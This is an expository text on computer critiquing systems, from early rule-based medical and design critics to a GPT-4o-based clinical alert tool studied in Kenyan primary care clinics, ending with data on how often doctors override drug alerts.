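Efforts to make people more sceptical can also backfire, because a person who rejects more bad advice may reject more good advice too. If the machine is much more accurate than its user, this can cause more errors than it prevents. In the tutoring experiment, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, but no group averaged more than 77 per cent with its help, so participants would have scored higher on average by accepting every verdict.

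The PulmoFoundation trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), is a more realistic example. It tested an AI model that diagnoses lung disease from tissue samples. Eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without the model's help, with a four-week break in between. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2 per cent. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. The other 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong. Across the trial, diagnoses improved with the model's help more often than they got worse.

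The model made so few errors that a pathologist who distrusted it would have had little to gain and much to lose. The icing aid was wrong about 13 times as often, and its errors could make an aircraft stall. How far a person should defer therefore depends on the machine's error rate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The lung researchers could measure the error rate because they knew the correct diagnoses, but people using an aid in a new situation usually do not know the right answers.

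## How a critiquing system works

ONCOCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built to help doctors treat cancer patients, began as a recommending aid. It produced a treatment plan, mostly a set of drugs and doses, and the doctor accepted or changed it. Doctors complained about having to override plans that often differed only slightly from their own. In the early 1980s the designers changed the program so that the doctor entered a plan first. The program then compared it with its own plan and reported only differences that seemed large enough to matter.

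In *Design Critiquing Systems*, Robbins (1998) surveyed 13 critiquing systems, the earliest of which was ONCOCIN. He traced the idea of critiquing to a 1980 study of doctors' attitudes, in which doctors accepted programs that helped them manage patients but tended to oppose any that intruded on their decisions. Most of the 13 systems were research prototypes that were little used in practice. The systems covered subjects as different as anaesthesia, roofs and ships' antennas, but worked in much the same way.

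### From the user's plan to the criticism

A critic needs a description of the problem and the user's solution. An anaesthetist using ATTENDING, which Perry Miller developed at Yale, enters the patient's conditions and a plan for the anaesthetic. TraumaTIQ, a critic for emergency treatment of injuries such as gunshot wounds, receives the plan one order at a time, as a doctor or nurse records it.

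The critic may also need information about the user's goal, since the same choice can be a fault in one plan and sensible in another. In JANUS, a critic for kitchen layouts, the designer fills in a form with questions such as how large the family is and whether the cook is left-handed. If the cook lives alone, JANUS turns off its rules for family kitchens. TraumaTIQ infers the goal from the doctor's orders. When a doctor orders a chest X-ray, it infers that the doctor is checking for air in the chest cavity and may criticize the X-ray as premature. If the inference is wrong, the criticism will be about something the doctor was not trying to do.

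Next, the critic either compares the user's solution with one of its own or tests it against rules. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, call the component that does this a difference analyser. It also looks for the explanation that will disturb the user's solution least. This step can produce many possible faults, so the critic needs a threshold for which ones to show. A low threshold lets through trivial complaints, which users may learn to ignore, while a high one hides some real faults. TraumaTIQ estimates how much harm each departure from its own plan could do, and classes the departure as tolerable, non-critical or critical.

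The critic then has to describe the fault to the user. Most early critics used prepared sentences, sometimes with blanks for the details. Silverman and Wenig thought the response should depend on why the user went wrong. A user who knows a rule but overlooked it needs a reminder, while one who never learned it needs a short lesson. To tell these cases apart, designers have to study the mistakes people make as well as the correct way to do the task.

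Finally, the user revises the solution or rejects the criticism. A revised solution needs checking again because, as Robbins points out, fixing one problem often causes another. ATTENDING did not prompt users for a revised plan, so it had no record of whether they followed its advice.

Users may also change their solutions before the critic responds. Four professional designers of telephone menus tried a critic called VDDE, and all four began to anticipate its objections and work around them. This is useful if they have understood the rules, but Robbins warned that a designer who misunderstands a rule may avoid good choices out of a kind of superstition.

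### Differential and analytical critics

ONCOCIN was a differential critic, which means it generated its own solution and reported how the user's differed. JANUS was an analytical critic. It tested the designer's kitchen layout against rules about where units should stand in relation to one another, without producing a layout of its own.

ATTENDING is harder to classify. Irandoust describes it as a differential system that breaks the anaesthetist's plan into goals and subgoals, then evaluates each one using its own solution generator. According to Robbins, ATTENDING and its successors relied on stored standard plans and did not generate new ones. Either way, the program compared the user's plan with a preferred approach.

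One of those successors, HT-ATTENDING, critiqued treatment for high blood pressure and used both methods. In one example, a 59-year-old woman with a history of heart failure was taking a diuretic and a beta blocker, and her doctor proposed adding 20 mg a day of a third drug, guanethidine. Guanethidine was in the last step of the program's four-step standard plan, so the program suggested trying a drug from the third step first. It also warned against beta blockers for patients with uncontrolled heart failure. This warning came from a rule about the drug and required no comparison of plans. If the doctor still wanted guanethidine, the program advised starting at 10 mg.

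Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, argued that critiquing avoided the social and legal problems of programs that in effect tell physicians how to practise medicine. This is less true of a differential critic, which compares the doctor's plan with its own. ONCOCIN, for example, explained its own plan wherever the doctor's differed, which implied that the doctor should bring their plan closer to it.

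When a task has several good solutions, a differential critic may report a sound but unusual one as faulty simply because it differs from the critic's own. Irandoust notes that if the two solutions are fundamentally different, the critic can show that its own works well but cannot explain what is wrong with the user's.

For example, suppose a differential critic had used the flight-planning program's default search to generate its own routes. In the Portland case, it would have flagged the wider path around the storm as unnecessarily long, although the researchers considered it reasonable. In the Cheyenne case, the default search produced the dangerous eastern route, so the critic would have flagged the better western route when pilots chose it.

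An analytical critic accepts any solution that satisfies its rules, however unusual. But a solution can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. For example, a kitchen might have every unit in the right place but be too dark to cook in, and a critic with rules only about the position of units would accept it. As Robbins put it, avoiding detectable errors is necessary for a good design but not sufficient.

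Some designers have combined the methods. Irandoust cites a medical program that compared the user's diagnosis with its own and checked it against a library of obvious mistakes. The combination catches more faults, but the comparison can still produce objections to a sound diagnosis.

### A route tested by three rules

Suppose an airliner has enough fuel for five hours and cruises at 420 knots. The pilot plans a route of 1,680 nautical miles that stays well clear of some storms. He expects to land after four hours with an hour's fuel left. An analytical critic tests the plan with three rules:

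- **Fuel:** warn if less than 45 minutes' fuel will remain on arrival.
- **Storms:** warn if the route passes within 20 miles of a storm's forecast position.
- **Turbulence:** warn if the route crosses an area of forecast moderate turbulence.

The pilot has overlooked a 40-knot headwind, which cuts the aircraft's ground speed to 380 knots. The flight will take about 4 hours 25 minutes and leave only 35 minutes' fuel, so the fuel alert is correct. The turbulence alert is a false alarm because its rule does not account for altitude. The turbulence is above 35,000 feet, and the aircraft will cross the area at 31,000.

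To save fuel, the pilot shortens the route to 1,560 miles by flying between two storms. He will now land with about 54 minutes of fuel left. The route passes 25 miles from the forecast position of each storm, so the critic gives no storm warning. But if the forecast is wrong and the storms drift together, the gap could close with the aircraft inside it.

| Rule | Route around the storms | Route through the gap |
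|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Correct alert | No alert needed |
| Storms | No alert needed | Miss |
| Turbulence | False alarm | False alarm |

The critic's fuel alert was correct, but the pilot's response to it made the route more dangerous. The only alert still on his screen is the false one about turbulence.

Raising the storm threshold from 20 miles to 30 would catch this gap, but it would also produce a warning whenever a route passed 25 miles from a single, slow-moving storm. A separate rule about narrow gaps would cause fewer false alarms, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

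The miss occurs because the rule checks each storm separately. Irandoust, drawing on Miller's work, says simple rules are enough when designers can write a rule for each wrong answer, the standards are few and objective, only one or two outcomes are correct, and the critic can judge each part of the task independently. Route planning fails to meet at least the last two conditions. A critic for such a task may have to judge the plan as a whole, which nobody had yet attempted, according to Irandoust.

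### Partial knowledge and silence

None of the three rules could find a route, but even with this partial knowledge the critic caught a serious mistake. Designers can also add or change a rule without affecting the rest. HYDRA, a successor to JANUS, had only 24 rules, and its developers reported that it helped both amateur and expert kitchen designers.

For the most part, only analytical critics can work with partial knowledge. A differential critic has to solve the problem before it can compare solutions, so it needs a complete description of the problem, just as a recommending aid does.

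A critic may also lack information about the case. Irandoust describes a simulation in which human reviewers took the critic's place and used patients' records to comment on general practitioners' decisions. Over 87 visits, the reviewers asked for more information 90 times, and the doctors answered 64 per cent of the requests. After seeing the answers, the reviewers left 74 per cent of their comments unchanged, revised the other 26 per cent and added 15 new ones. A program might do worse than these reviewers, since it may not fill in gaps as easily as a person.

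A critic can't detect some faults from the solution alone. KRI/AG, a critic with about 70 rules for screen layouts, drew on a guideline that the most frequently used menu items should have keyboard shortcuts. The program could not check this properly because a layout does not show which items people will use most.

A critic may therefore give no warning for several reasons. The solution may be sound. If it has a fault, the critic may have no rule for it or lack the information to detect it, or the fault may fall below the threshold. The rule may also be turned off. JANUS turns off rules automatically for some kitchens, and Argo, a critic for software design, has a "Hush" button that disables a criticism for several minutes.

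ATTENDING went further and praised every part of a plan that it did not criticise. The more positive tone was meant to make the program more acceptable. But Robbins reports that its knowledge was too limited for it to be an effective critic in practice, so it could praise an anaesthetist for a choice it was unable to assess. It was used mainly for training.

A critic could list the checks it has made and those it could not make, so that users don't take its silence as approval. In the route example, the pilot would see that the program had measured the distance to each storm but had not checked whether the gap might close.

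### When to intervene

Designers have to decide whether a critic should comment during the task or wait for a finished solution, and whether it should comment automatically or on request. Early criticism reaches users while they still remember why they made a choice, and before they have built other decisions on it. It can also break their concentration. A critic that waits can examine how the whole solution fits together, but by then a fault may take a lot of work to repair.

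Leaving the timing to the user does not necessarily solve this. In one study that Irandoust cites, designers often called on the critic too late, after they had put considerable work into a poor solution. But professional designers who used automatic critics found that the interruptions could interfere with creative work. JANUS offered both automatic criticism and a command that checked the whole kitchen.

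The developers of Framer, a critic for screen layouts, suggested interrupting the user after a doubtful choice that later choices are likely to depend on. A critic for pilots would then interrupt over a doubtful decision about which side of a storm to pass, but could delay criticizing a small change near the destination. Displaying criticism in a separate window also lets users finish what they are doing before they read it.

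Some systems intervene even earlier. SEDAR helps engineers design roofs. As soon as an engineer starts to place a piece of equipment, the system marks the areas where it cannot go. Silverman found some support for early help in an experiment with probability problems. After three rounds of criticism, 69 per cent of answers were correct, compared with 4 per cent in a control group. When people also received explanations before they began, all the answers were correct. Strictly speaking, such help is guidance rather than critiquing, because the person has not yet proposed anything.

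### Fault only, or fault and remedy

A critic can only report a fault, or it can also propose a remedy. Framer displayed "Add a menu bar" instead of reporting that the menu bar was missing, and the user could press a button to have the program add it. Robbins favoured this kind of help because it saves effort and makes users more likely to act on the criticism.

A critic that proposes its own remedy becomes a recommending aid, because the user has to judge the program's solution. There is little risk if the remedy is to add a menu bar. The risk is greater if a route critic warns that fuel will be low and then proposes the shorter route between the storms. The pilot faces all the difficulties of judging a machine's proposal, including the chance that it shares the program's assumptions about the weather.

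The pilot still has his own route to compare, but he has just learned that it is faulty. In the Cheyenne case, several pilots accepted the computer's poor route after finding a fault in their only alternative. Pilots could similarly accept a poor remedy if the system offers it along with its criticism.

Withholding remedies also has a drawback, because the user has to find the correction, which may take knowledge he lacks or, as in Pritchett's study, extra time. A compromise is to name several alternatives without choosing between them. For example, Argo can list other software components that would fit a design, with a note that they may be better or worse than the current one. This still limits what the user is likely to consider, but he has to compare the alternatives himself.

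### Language models as critics

The early critics depended on rules or plans that people had written, and most users had to enter their solutions in a fixed form. A language model can process a plan written in ordinary prose, including the reasons for it. If a pilot wrote that he had chosen the gap between the storms to save fuel, the model might generate a question about what he would do if the gap closed, even if nobody had written a rule about gaps. It can therefore cover many more kinds of fault and word each criticism to suit the plan.

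Anyone can inspect the 20-mile storm rule, argue about the distance and change it, but a model with a general instruction to look for dangers applies a standard that nobody has fully written down. If it objects to a route 25 miles from a storm, the pilot can ask why, but the explanation may not describe what produced the objection. Designers can add written rules to the instructions to make the standard clearer, but the model may not apply every rule each time.

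The criticisms may also vary between runs because language models usually generate text with some randomness. The same plan can produce a warning about the gap on one run and none on the next. Small changes in the plan's wording can also affect whether the warning appears. A fixed rule gives the same result whenever the inputs are the same.

Running the model several times helps somewhat, but designers must then choose which criticisms to show. Showing every criticism from any run catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. Showing only criticisms that recur removes some random false alarms, but the model can still make the same mistake or miss the same fault in every run.

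False alarms from a language model may be harder to dismiss than the turbulence warning in the route example. A pilot who knows the rule behind that warning can see that it does not account for altitude. A language model can give a fluent, specific reason for a fault that does not exist, and the pilot may find it as persuasive as the tutors found GPT-4's explanations.

A designer can have fixed rules calculate fuel and distances and have the model look for problems the rules do not cover. The program could then list exactly which rules it had applied, but not which dangers the model had considered, because an instruction to look for dangers does not show which ones the model considered.

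## Trials of critics in a blood-bank task and in Kenyan clinics

Philip Smith, who worked on the flight-planning experiments, also helped develop the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA), a critic for hospital blood banks. In the 1990s he and his colleagues tested whether medical technologists made fewer mistakes with AIDA than with no aid. Researchers in Kenya have since run the same kind of test in working clinics, using a critic based on a language model.

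### Identifying antibodies with AIDA

People who have had a transfusion or a pregnancy sometimes develop antibodies against other people's red blood cells. Each antibody attaches to a particular antigen, a marker on the surface of the cell. If a patient receives blood with that antigen, the antibodies can destroy the new cells, and the reaction can be fatal. Before a transfusion, a technologist must therefore identify the patient's antibodies so that the blood bank can choose blood without the matching antigens.

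The technologist mixes the patient's plasma with a panel of perhaps ten samples of red cells, each with a known set of antigens. A reaction means the patient has an antibody to something on those cells. No reaction usually rules out antibodies to any antigen on those cells. Suppose the plasma reacts with three samples, all of which carry two antigens called K and E. A fourth sample carries E but not K, and it does not react. That rules out an antibody to E and leaves an antibody to K as the likely answer. Real cases can be much harder, because some antibodies react weakly and a patient may have several whose reactions hide one another.

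This reasoning can go wrong in four main ways. A technologist may rule out an antibody when the results don't justify it, or fail to rule one out when they do. She may stop at a plausible answer without running further tests to confirm it. Or she may settle on an answer that conflicts with some of the reactions or is very unlikely to begin with. A designer can write rules for all four, which makes the task better suited to a critic than route planning is.

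*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports a trial in which two groups of technologists worked on four cases. One group used the critic, which commented on their reasoning as they worked, and the other had no decision support. The group with the critic made far fewer misdiagnoses, a difference that chance would produce less than 5 times in a million. In three of the cases, nobody who used the critic reached a wrong diagnosis.

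The program's knowledge was not fully adequate for the fourth case, and the researchers found only a trend towards fewer errors there. They still thought the trend was notable, because people usually have trouble recovering from a brittle program's faulty reasoning. In their view, technologists who did the task themselves had a basis for judging the computer's reasoning.

That may be right, but the evidence is thin, because both the trend and the apparent harm in the Cheyenne flight-planning case could be due to chance. The two programs also fell short in different ways, since the flight planner displayed a definite and dangerous route, whereas a critic that lacks a rule may give no warning. A critic that gave the technologists equally definite wrong advice would be a harder test.

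The Ohio State University team that developed AIDA also evaluated it. Because the control group worked without any aid, the experiment can't show how technologists would have done with a program that named the antibody first.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a year's internship. Clinical officers treat the full range of everyday illnesses, often without a senior doctor to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed a computerised check on clinical officers' work.

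In 2019 Penda introduced decision trees that displayed reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent, although Penda was also making other efforts to improve care. Many other problems had no reminders. In February 2024 Penda added a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits, and they often ignored comments that were correct.

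The version that Penda introduced in January 2025, AI Consult 2.0, runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider:

- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
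- **Yellow** means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a serious concern and opens a pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but doesn't have to follow it.

In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription.

AI Consult is a critic because it responds to what the clinician has already written, but it is not a pure critic because it suggests remedies as well as pointing out faults. Its comments on a patient's history could also influence a diagnosis that the clinician has yet to make.

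Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Checking each field as the clinician left it solved that problem but created others. In early testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of a half-written note, which produced another red alert.

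Penda also had to adjust which problems triggered a red alert. A missing temperature or blood pressure still did, because so much else depends on vital signs. Gaps in the patient's history had also been triggering red alerts. These alerts were not unreasonable, but satisfying them all would have required clinicians to change their note-taking drastically, so Penda relaxed that threshold. The green tick was useful because without it clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming.

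### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to 57 of 106 clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. The model also checked the other 49 clinicians' records in the background, with its alerts hidden, so the researchers could see what it would have flagged. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI and most of the others for Penda, so the organisations that supplied the model and deployed the tool also evaluated it. OpenAI selected a panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. To keep the ratings independent, the physicians worked without knowing about AI Consult or which clinicians had used it.

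The physicians read the notes from each visit and gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for the patient history, the choice of tests, the diagnosis and the treatment. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main analysis covered visits from 1 March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. In the group with AI Consult, diagnostic errors were 16 per cent less common and treatment errors were 13 per cent less common.

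These are relative reductions, and errors were common in both groups. The published results imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35 per cent of visits without the tool and 29 per cent with it. For treatment errors, the figures were about 57 and 49 per cent. At those rates, using the tool in about 18 visits would prevent one diagnostic error, and using it in about 14 would prevent one treatment error.

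The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two of them rated each of 1,387 visits, and their agreement on whether there was an error was only modestly better than chance (Fleiss' kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement like this is more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create one, as long as it affects both equally.

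A more serious difficulty is that the physicians judged only the notes and never saw the patients. A clinician who asked about a symptom but did not write it down could be marked down for it, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32 per cent, but some of that fall was probably due to better record-keeping. The objection applies less to diagnosis and treatment, but it still applies, since a physician can judge a diagnosis only against the evidence in the note.

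The researchers also had two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits. The models' ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 22 and 19 per cent, both larger than the reduction in the physicians' ratings. The physicians' ratings are the better evidence because, as Korom and colleagues acknowledge, clinicians with the tool may have been writing for one language model in a way that suited another's standards.

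### What the colours meant

The control group also had alerts, though they were hidden, so the researchers could compare the final colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings. The table shows how often the physicians found an error.

| Final colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
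| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, errors were more common in visits marked with colours closer to red. For tests, a clinician with a green tick was about as likely to have made an error as one with a red alert.

Physicians found errors in a third of the treatment plans that the model had marked with a green tick, though some of these may be the physicians' own mistakes. Even so, a clinician who takes the tick to mean that the treatment is right will often be wrong, and showing a tick may encourage that assumption more than showing nothing would.

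Clinicians noticed the opposite kind of mistake. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Another said the tool kept changing its approach to treatment, which is to be expected of a language model. Still, all 36 clinicians who answered the survey said the tool had improved their care, though 21 others with access to it did not answer.

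### Getting clinicians to respond

In the first weeks, clinicians with AI Consult mostly failed to act on its alerts. Penda measured this by the share of visits in which the last check of any part of the record was still red. That share began at 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, though only one group could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the red alerts and judged most of them good, so it set out to change how clinicians used the tool.

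Clinicians who used the tool well coached their colleagues, and clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Penda also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, since some had been finishing them after the patient left to collect the medicine. Each clinician was told what share of their visits were left in red and how they ranked against colleagues. By the end of the study, the rate had fallen to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and remained at about 40 per cent among those without it. The clinicians with the highest rates did not improve, and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians had lost interest.

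The reduction in errors also grew for three of the four ratings. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

Korom and colleagues credit the active rollout for much of this growth. It probably helped, but the software improved too. During the first month, the tool had become slow under heavy use and red alerts did not appear reliably. Penda fixed these faults, revised the instructions to the model and gave clinicians time to practise, all before or alongside the coaching. Every clinician with the tool received both the coaching and these other changes, so the study cannot isolate the effect of coaching. The confidence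 intervals for the two periods also overlap.

The ranking carried its own risk, because a clinician can turn a red alert green by changing the treatment or by rewording the note, and the rate of visits left in red does not distinguish the two. The physicians' ratings are some evidence that care changed as well as wording. Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts in the first place as the weeks passed, which may mean they were learning from it.

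Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. Reviewers found no case in which its advice had caused harm. In three of the seven, an alert could have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen it or acted on it. One of these patients was an infant with a low oxygen level, who died. The model had produced several red alerts advising oxygen and a further check of the child's breathing, but this was early in the first month, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. In three other cases the model missed the problem, including a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. In the last case, the tool had too little information about the visit to help.

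In the control group, showing clinicians the hidden red alerts might have prevented harm in three of the five reported cases. One was a young adult with chest pain who also died. These cases suggest what a critic could achieve if clinicians acted on its alerts, but reviewers who know how a case ended can easily overestimate how clear the warning would have seemed at the time.

### The randomised trial

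The 2025 study found no clear difference in patient outcomes. Eight days later, about 3.8 per cent of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. More than 60 per cent of patients gave no answer. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in the same network with patients' health as the main outcome.

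The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and the health organisation PATH sponsored it. Researchers from Kenyan institutes and the University of Birmingham worked on it with staff from PATH and Penda. It was more independent than the earlier study, but two of the researchers held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice during the development of AI Consult. OpenAI had no part in designing, running or analysing the trial.

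The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Randomising clinicians instead of patients made sense because a clinician who used the tool for one patient would probably remember its advice when treating the next. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians then judged the reported problems without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

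Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinicians had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes both a substantial benefit and a slight harm, so the trial did not establish that the tool reduced treatment failures.

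The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted result favours the tool. This can happen when the groups draw different proportions of their patients from each clinic. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever saw them, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but the benefit appears only after adjustment and is not statistically significant, so the evidence for it is weak.

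Physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74 per cent higher for the diagnosis, 71 per cent higher for the treatment plan and 68 per cent higher for the completeness of the notes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* put the improvement in ratings in its headline and the lack of a significant effect on patients underneath.

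The trial's more concrete measures of care support that headline result less strongly. Clinicians with AI Consult were no better at using antibiotics correctly for patients with fever, avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs, diagnosing high blood pressure or recognising malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. But these measures depend less than the ratings do on how fully a clinician writes up a visit. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, which may have raised the ratings without changing what happened to the patient.

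Clinicians with the tool did worse on one measure, classifying 50 per cent of eligible patients as at risk of diabetes, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes. But the two groups had almost the same number of diagnosed patients (32 and 33), which gives that explanation little support. With so many comparisons, one small difference could also be due to chance.

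### Safety and the response to red alerts

The physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts. They considered 92 per cent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. That 4 per cent is a low rate, but if a third of visits across Penda's network set off a red alert, as in the earlier study, it would amount to more than a dozen poor alerts every day.

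Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The physicians thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28 per cent. If the physicians were right about the quality of the advice, the main explanation can't be that too many alerts were irrelevant, which is why hospital doctors often override them. The trial did not use incentives or enforcement to make clinicians respond, so it largely lacked the kind of pressure that had accompanied falling rates of ignored alerts a few months earlier.

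There were 33 serious adverse events during the trial (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. These numbers are far too small to show that the tool is as safe as ordinary care. Researchers calculated that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

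### Why better decisions may not show in patients' health

A correct decision improves a patient's health only if the wrong one would have led to a worse outcome. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the control group's visits, but in the trial only 2 per cent of the control group's treatments failed. The great majority of errors must therefore have done no detectable harm within two weeks.

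By a rough calculation, the trial was too small to detect a benefit of the size the earlier study suggests. If every treatment failure were due to a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13 per cent of those errors, as in the earlier study, failures would fall from 2.0 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall to 1 per cent, which is four times as large. On their assumptions about statistical power, detecting the smaller fall would take roughly 130,000 patients. The trial's result is therefore compatible with the earlier one and does not prove that the tool does nothing for patients.

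Some benefits would also come after the trial's 14-day follow-up. Treatment for high blood pressure prevents strokes years later. A patient who avoids an unnecessary antibiotic may feel no different, although less use of antibiotics slows the spread of resistant bacteria. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who heard a possible heart defect in an infant through her stethoscope. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch it, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If she had sent the child home, the trial might not have recorded a failure unless the defect had caused trouble within those 14 days. One clinician's account can't show how often such cases occur.

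Patients' own reports can even make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, 8 per cent of patients given inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12 per cent of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they thought they needed. If so, a critic that stops unnecessary prescriptions could improve care and also lead more patients to go to another clinic.

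Less favourable explanations are also possible. Clinicians may have improved their notes more than their decisions, or ignored the alerts that mattered most. The critic may have caught mainly harmless errors. The trial's results can't distinguish these possibilities from a real but small benefit.

The control group may also have benefited from AI Consult. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, which employed only a little over 100 clinical officers, so many of them must have taken part in both. Some of the control group had therefore probably just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult, and if they had learned from it, they would have kept some of that benefit during the trial. Clinicians also shared buildings and could pass on what they had learned, and a software fault briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool.

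### Critics against no aid

The evidence that a critic reduces errors compared with no aid is fairly good. Errors fell with both a rule-based program in a narrow laboratory task and a language model in general practice, though by very different amounts. AIDA eliminated misdiagnosis in the cases it could handle, while about half of the treatment plans in the 2025 study were still faulty with AI Consult. Part of the difference may arise because antibody identification has definite answers and designers can list most of the ways to get it wrong. In general practice, even the physicians who rated the visits often disagreed about what the errors were.

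Comparing the critics with no aid also doesn't show why they helped. AI Consult gave clinicians specific advice, but it also made them stop and reread what they had written. In the 2025 study, the typical visit lasted 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it. Clinicians might have caught some of the same errors if a pop-up had only asked them to reread their notes. Testing this would require a control group that received such a prompt, and none of these studies had one.

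Systems that recommend an answer can also improve on unaided work. Skitka's students did better overall with an aid that told them which button to press, and pathologists made more correct diagnoses with a model that supplied a diagnosis. Penda could have had GPT-4o propose a diagnosis and treatment as soon as the clinician entered the symptoms. Clinicians might have made fewer errors that way than with AI Consult, or they might have accepted more of the model's mistakes.

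## Why people override critics' alerts

An override is a decision to proceed despite an alert. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts that reviewers examined, although the reviewers thought most of the advice was good. Hospital doctors elsewhere override computer warnings far more often, frequently with good reason.

The best records of overrides come from order-entry software, which doctors use to prescribe drugs. The software acts as an analytical critic, checking each order against the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and against the usual dose. If the order breaks a rule, a warning appears, usually in a pop-up box, and the doctor can cancel the order, change it or go ahead.

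### How often doctors override

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of alerts about drugs that may be dangerous together. It estimates from the combined results that doctors overrode 79.8 per cent of these alerts (95 per cent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

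Older override rates are similar. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a range of 49 to 96 per cent from a 2006 review. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a range of 46 to 96 per cent across 23 studies of many kinds of drug alert. The reviews cover different mixes of alerts, so they can't show a precise trend, but they give little sign of improvement.

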